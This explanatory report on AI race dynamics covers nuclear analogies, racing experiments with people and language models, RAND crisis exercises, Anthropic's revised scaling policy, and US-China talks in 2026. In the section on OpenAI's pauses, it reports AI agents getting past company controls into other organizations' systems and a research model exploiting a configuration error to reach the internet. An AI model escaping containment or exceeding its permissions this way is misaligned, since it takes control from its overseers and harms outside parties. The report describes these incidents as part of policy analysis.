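Fearon's argument applies mostly to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does, and a state with AGI might still dominate the others. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make a nuclear power quicker to launch in a crisis.

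The early nuclear era partly supports Fearon. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it neither took over the world nor stopped the Soviet Union from building its own. The arms race that followed was still extremely dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "1 in 3 to even".

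Nuclear comparisons are more useful for understanding how governments behave when they fear each other than for understanding the technology. Governments built the bomb for themselves, whereas companies build AI for millions of customers. A bomb can't improve itself or copy itself to another country, and it has no goals. Nuclear strategists also had years to develop hotlines and treaties, while the balance between AI developers can change in weeks.

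One Cold War precedent applies fairly well to AI. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want the Soviets to lose control of their weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment research for the same reason. But this could give a rival more than sharing the locks did, since a method that makes AI follow orders reliably could also make the rival's AI more useful.

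### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough weapons to respond. They propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop defenses against a rival's AI-enabled military. This plan doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

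Much of the pressure to race comes from the belief that a country couldn't survive coming second. A country that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to cut corners on safety or attack. It also wouldn't need to predict who would reach AGI first, or when. Preparing to survive a rival's lead is most promising if Fearon is right that a lead wouldn't be decisive. It wouldn't work if superintelligence could overcome any defense.

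Resilience is also an argument against a centralized project. If several companies train frontier models at many sites, an attack on one of them does limited damage, whereas a national project could be a single point of failure.

The strategy is weaker against loss of control. Better cybersecurity might help contain a rogue AI, but the strategy doesn't limit how fast companies develop systems that could escape control. It could also undermine MAIM, because rivals can't use the threat of sabotage to stop an AI industry that can withstand it. If both countries protected their projects well, each would have less to fear from a sudden attack, but neither could easily stop the other from building something dangerous.

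## Experiments and simulation games about AI races

Strategic analysts have to guess how people would behave in a race to AGI, but experiments and role-playing games let researchers observe some of that behavior directly. In an experiment, participants follow fixed rules, and researchers can compare groups that differ in one respect. In a role-playing game, a facilitator leads experts or officials through a simulated crisis while they argue about what to do.

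### A race between two people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the models of races with many rounds, recruited 471 people online for the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against another participant, chosen at random. In every round, both decided at the same time whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points in that round. Two safe companies earned 1 point each, two unsafe ones earned 2 each, and an unsafe company facing a safe one earned 2.4 while its rival earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a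 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points.

A winning or tied company could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a company that had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. A losing company faced no risk and kept its points from the rounds.

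The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
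| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player can beat a rival that never makes an unsafe move by making just one, which adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Always playing unsafe against such a rival is worthwhile only when the maximum risk is low.

Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's choices in an earlier gambling task to predict how often they would be unsafe in the race. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time. This may be partly because someone who is unsafe only once or twice faces similar odds of a setback in either group, as the table shows. But the average player was unsafe more than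 half the time, which meant a setback risk of about a third in the 60 percent group and about half in the 90 percent group.

In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, people chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. The researchers added this group after the first results didn't fit their model, and ran it on different dates. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The much smaller danger may well have affected people's behavior, but the researchers assigned only rivals at random, not risk levels, so the groups could have differed for other reasons.

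The other results come from patterns the researchers looked for afterward. The clearest is that players responded to their rival's last choice. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose unsafely were about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the player's own last choice, position in the race and risk level. This finding is the most likely to hold outside the experiment, because people in many other repeated games also tend to return the treatment they get. It doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, since both were reacting to everything that had happened before. The second round would allow a cleaner test, because players were paired at random and a rival's first move couldn't depend on the opponent.

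The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

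The low stakes are a reason for caution in applying these results to companies, but the rule about setbacks may be a more important one. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so losing protected a player. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival was always unsafe could expect about 17 points by being safe once, unsafe afterward, and losing narrowly, but only 7 by matching the rival and tying. Losing a race to AGI would not protect a company if the winner lost control of its AI.

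Players also saw their rival's progress and accumulated risk after every round, which real developers usually can't do. But they couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or call in an inspector, so the experiment tests how people respond to competitive pressure without the institutions that might relieve it.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Five of the models are smaller, cheaper versions from OpenAI and Google, despite the word "frontier" in the paper's title. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

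The models varied widely in how often they made unsafe choices. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

A model with a humanlike average did not necessarily play like a person. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The models' narrower range is less surprising given that the human records came from 340 different people, whereas each model's 60 records came from one system. But if rival firms or ministries took advice from the same model, they might all make the same move at once.

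Claude Opus 5 was unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and almost never when it was 90 percent. This works well when two copies of the same model play each other. As the table shows, two players who are always unsafe each have a slightly higher expected payoff than two safe players at the lowest risk, and a far lower one at the highest.

Opus's choices were also closer than people's to the predictions of game theory at those two extremes. Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy successful strategies. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of its main version, 99 percent of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and only 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People's choices did not shift this sharply. The model resembles them only when its players copy success loosely and sometimes pick a strategy at random.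 This is a reason to doubt that real developers would show the sharp thresholds that such models produce.

The strongest influence on the language models was the personality that some of the researchers' prompts gave the executive running the company, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the lowest step to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk in the gambling task had almost no relation to behavior in the race. A model's play may therefore reflect its prompt more than any lasting preference for safety.

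It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time and expected earnings 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story. Larger models such as Claude Opus 5 would probably do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood what was happening in the race.

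The researchers tested larger races only with the two OpenAI models, again playing against copies of themselves.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4-nano was far more reckless in these races than in races of two, where it was unsafe about 54 percent of the time, but the researchers didn't run a matching two-company version. The payoffs also change with the number of companies. If every company is safe, each one earns 1 point a round in a race of two and a third of a point in a race of three, but loses a fifth of a point in a race of five. A model that became more reckless might be responding to the lower reward for safety rather than to the extra rivals. With only ten races for each combination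 of model, risk level and group size, these results neither support nor undermine the mathematical argument that more developers means less safety.

### Games about AGI crises

A government would argue in meetings before deciding how to respond to a rival's AGI project, and role-playing games reproduce those arguments better than an experiment with two options does. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are the largest series. Girven, writing about RAND's work, counts 52 sessions in one year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for more than 1,400 player hours in total. Each session lasted two hours, so about 13 people attended on average. According to RAND, the number of sessions has since reached the hundreds.

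The players play senior American officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The players decide what the crisis means for national security, consider options their staffs have prepared, and agree on a recommendation. The *Infinite Potential* report on the "Two Moonshots" scenario (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a sign that AI may be about to transform the world. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four sessions of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario.

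In a third scenario, "Viral Uplift", states race to acquire biological weapons developed with AI. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on those sessions, players' views of the threat and their recommendations consistently depended on how they judged a few key issues, including whether AI completely changes what is possible with biological weapons or only makes existing methods more effective. This fits Karl Mueller's argument that a decision to attack a rival's AI program would depend more on what leaders believed about AGI than on what it could do. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful either way.

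RAND's European branch has run similar exercises with serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The exercises are about handling a crisis rather than winning a race, though a government racing to AGI might face the same kind of crisis.

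The American exercises also leave out part of a race, because all the players are on the same side. The exercises can show, for example, that officials would favor sabotaging a Chinese project, but not how Beijing would respond.

In *Intelligence Rising*, a separate tabletop game, competing teams represent the United States, China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each team's moves change the situation for the others, so players can end up in a race that none of them wanted. They can also see tensions between a government and its own companies, which would not appear in a game with only two countries. But games with competing teams are hard to compare, because one early decision can change the rest of the game.

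The outcome of any such game also depends on rules that its designers had to invent. If they give a project that skips safety work a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, many games will end badly, and players will probably conclude that racing is dangerous. If the chance is 5 percent, the same players might conclude that the careful team was foolish to wait. Playing the game a hundred times wouldn't show which number was right. A facilitator can also influence the result by choosing which options to offer players or when to announce bad news.

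Researchers could make these games more like experiments by telling half the groups, chosen at random, that China was three months behind and the other half that it was three years behind, then comparing their recommendations. This would take many sessions of one scenario, because people in a group influence each other and each group would therefore count as a single observation. RAND's 52 sessions averaged only about six per scenario.

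Findings about how a government is organized transfer best from exercises to real emergencies. If senior officials in an exercise discover that no ministry has the authority to shut down a dangerous model, or that two ministries each expect the other to call the developer, they will have the same problem in a real emergency. The choices officials make in an exercise are less reliable predictions of what they would do in a real one. An official who recommends restraint in a two-hour exercise hasn't had to face an angry president, a falling stock market or intelligence reports that might be wrong.

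## How developers and governments acted under competitive pressure in 2026

In 2026 companies and governments faced real versions of the choices studied in racing experiments, where players risk only a few pounds, and in two-hour crisis exercises for officials. In most of the mathematical models, a developer cuts its precautions if it fears being overtaken, which people in the field call a race to the bottom. Some companies hope for a race to the top, in which competitors copy each other's safeguards. A decision fits neither pattern if the developer would have made it without any rivals.

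A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of which pattern applies, because a company that wants looser rules anyway can blame its competitors. What the company gave up, and when, is usually better evidence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to stop developing and releasing models that reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, until it had stricter safeguards ready.

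Other developers then wrote similar plans. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis by the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies in all. This is fairly good evidence of a race to the top, although Anthropic is crediting itself. Some of the later companies may have been preparing for laws in California, New York and the European Union that require such plans. Publishing a plan is also much easier than obeying it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

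On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy makes three promises that depend on what competitors do:

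| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
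| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of "cashing in" a lead by pausing to work on safety. It is hard to trigger, because leads among American firms seem to last only weeks and Anthropic can't see what its competitors are training. The second is a stag hunt: Anthropic will be careful if everyone else is, so one reckless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise. Neither promise covers a close race against a reckless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

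The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. Williams and Freund explain that such a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security. For AI research, the February policy set the threshold at making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. In July Anthropic said it wouldn't consider this threshold crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was no faster than before because other factors were slowing it. This makes sense if the danger is an intelligence explosion, but it also lets Anthropic's models do a great deal of AI research before they cross the threshold.

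Anthropic also made the change because of problems it would have faced even without competitors. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. RAND considers the highest level of security against thieves "currently not possible".

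The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A clause in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change accepts that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that the company was responsible for this. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

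The biggest change was that Anthropic now plans for weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it planned for strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It kept the safeguards already in place, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it had also planned to protect more advanced models against theft by hostile governments, and it now only recommends this protection to the whole industry.

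In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and described the addition as mostly a clarification. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This wording leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

The February change is a clear case of competition weakening a safety promise, even if Anthropic might never have kept that promise. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They still think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't honor. But they argue that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

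### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents got past the company's controls and into other organizations' systems. The company paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI said that for two weeks it stopped training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and that it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

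In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

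In late October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. If they found the flaws after October 1, OpenAI restarted too early by its own standard, but they may have found them during the pause.

It is hard to measure how much the pauses set OpenAI back. Together they lasted about 25 days, roughly a fifth of a four-month lead over China. OpenAI didn't lose all of that time, because the August pause covered only some of its training and its researchers could do other work. The September pause stopped training, evaluation and internal use of the top models, but OpenAI could still sell its existing ones. The ban on internet access may set OpenAI back more than the pauses did if it makes some skills harder to train.

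Any gain competitors made from the pauses isn't obvious from outside. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than seven weeks after it resumed training, and its business customers' use of frontier models grew quickly over a period that includes both pauses. But without the pauses, OpenAI might have released a stronger model, or the same one sooner. To measure what competitors gained, researchers would need OpenAI's original schedule and a record of which customers it lost.

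Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested early in the year that no AI company could slow down alone without input from regulators. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one would stop for a year to solve alignment. OpenAI had a list of security flaws to fix and could restart once it had fixed them, whereas nobody knows how to tell when alignment is solved.

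A company whose agents break into other organizations' systems can expect lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators, and OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leading firm may refuse even a slowdown that would set it back only slightly, so OpenAI probably expected the repairs to be worth the delay. The pauses fit neither a race to the bottom nor imitation. A company might decide differently if most of the harm fell on people who couldn't sue.

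### Executives who asked for limits

Executives also called for restraint. In a September 12 essay, Dario Amodei warned about a Chinese lead and asked the United States to keep its chip export controls and take other measures to slow China, Mint reports. On the same day, Sam Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi should both get the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal on AI. He said the two countries shouldn't risk losing control of the technology in a race to dominate it, and that an agreement would be "like a one-page document", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

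Until a government accepts a rule that binds everyone, a company gives up little by asking for it, so the request is weaker evidence of caution than a pause. A request to slow only Chinese developers is weaker evidence still, because slowing them would help American companies even if AI posed no danger.

Export controls could make the race safer by widening the leader's lead, or less safe by raising enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. For example, if the United States has a lead of 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.2. If chip controls double the lead to 0.2 but also raise enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.2.

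Altman is probably right that an agreement could be short, since the promises are easy to write down. But each government would also want a way to catch the other cheating, and explaining how would take more than a page.

The White House also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies in September, but it doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI.

### Trump's change of position

Trump first responded to the warnings with hostility, complaining on social media in September of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Later that month he and Xi agreed at the White House to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

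Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day, in Washington, Trump told reporters that superintelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

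Trump had political reasons to change his position. Technology outages were growing in the United States, and he had replaced the White House cyber director. In the midterm elections, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and voters from both parties had shown that they opposed unrestricted building of data centers. James Chen, a political scientist at Tamkang University in Taiwan, said Trump "desperately needed a win", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump may have been sincere, but these pressures make the announcement weak evidence that he now sees the race differently.

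His remarks about chips at the same press conference were much more competitive. He wanted to sell China only older chips and said he would accept selling it none. He also said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centers abroad. A strict ban would conflict with the agreement for American companies to operate data centers in Abu Dhabi.

Trump's actions have never fully matched his opposition to regulation. In June his administration blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which did some harm to American businesses. It has been willing to restrict particular models when it saw a security risk, but much more reluctant to accept general rules that might slow all American developers.

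### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments had held no official talks on AI for two years before they decided to restart them.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Both say that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to restart official talks on AI |
| September 2026, Washington | They agree on an alert system for serious AI incidents |
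| November 2026, Shenzhen | According to American officials, they agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that there will be joint guardrails |

American officials had wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before the September summit. Their priority was a working group of officials who understood the technology and had authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI instead became one of several topics, including trade, for a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. A delay of a month or two matters more in AI talks than in most diplomacy because developers release new models every few weeks.

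On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, each could copy the other's safeguards, much as the Soviet Union could learn from American locks on nuclear weapons. Testing methods are also safer to share than alignment research, because a test that finds a dangerous ability doesn't by itself make a rival's model more useful.

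The results of the Shenzhen meeting are harder to establish because they come from separate accounts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in a television interview. Trump announced the guardrails. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary, and no major breakthrough was apparent. The White House had not yet published its own summary when the two outlets wrote about the meeting.

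The agreement on military decisions goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean very little, since an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI-generated list of targets is involved in the decision. The rule would help prevent the "flash war" that Brundage fears only if that officer had time to think. Each side would worry that its own officers would be slower than the other side's machines, and neither could easily check how the other's weapons made decisions.

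An alert system doesn't require either country to slow down, and both benefit if it keeps them from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government has to reveal how capable its newest models are, so the system does little to ease the fear that a rival is secretly pulling ahead.

The two governments kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. If the new controls work, they will remove one of the ways Chinese developers have made up for their shortage of chips.

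Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump has had less room to deliver on his promises since the midterms. The leaders are likely to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

### China's own record

China has regulated AI services for years, though partly to make chatbots repeat the Communist Party's positions. The country's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework in September 2026 and noted that AI is increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive. On paper, the Chinese government has said more about losing control of AI than the Trump administration has.

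China has not slowed down, however. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI could threaten Party rule, infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it. Governments usually respond to foreign threats by trying to get stronger. When Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, it encouraged them to copy the model's abilities rather than Anthropic's decision to restrict it. This fits the prediction that a country that falls behind will hurry. The warning in *Qiushi* came later and has not yet visibly changed policy.

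Being behind may also make the danger harder for Chinese developers to see. Some engineers at China's leading laboratories told The Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed distant because the technology was still so new. Zilan Qian suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behavior because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying AI's effects on society. If Qian is right that American laboratories see more dangerous behavior, sharing reports of incidents could do more to make Chinese developers careful than another public warning from an American executive, which Beijing can dismiss as a trick to hold China back.

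Chinese officials and state media have been consistent about their terms for cooperation. In July, when Xi called for human control of AI, he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a reference to American chip controls. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that China won't give up its right to develop advanced technology, and that talk of arms control could make the current gap permanent. It appeared after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. But the commentary proposes cooperation on reporting incidents and on testing whether AI agents exceed their permissions, which is close to what Bessent described in November.

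The two governments therefore seem more willing to cooperate on accidents than on speed. Even a limit that applied equally to both would look unfair to China. If China is four months behind and both countries halve the speed of their AI development, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs eight months instead of four to reach the level the United States has today. China would probably want something in return, most obviously chips.
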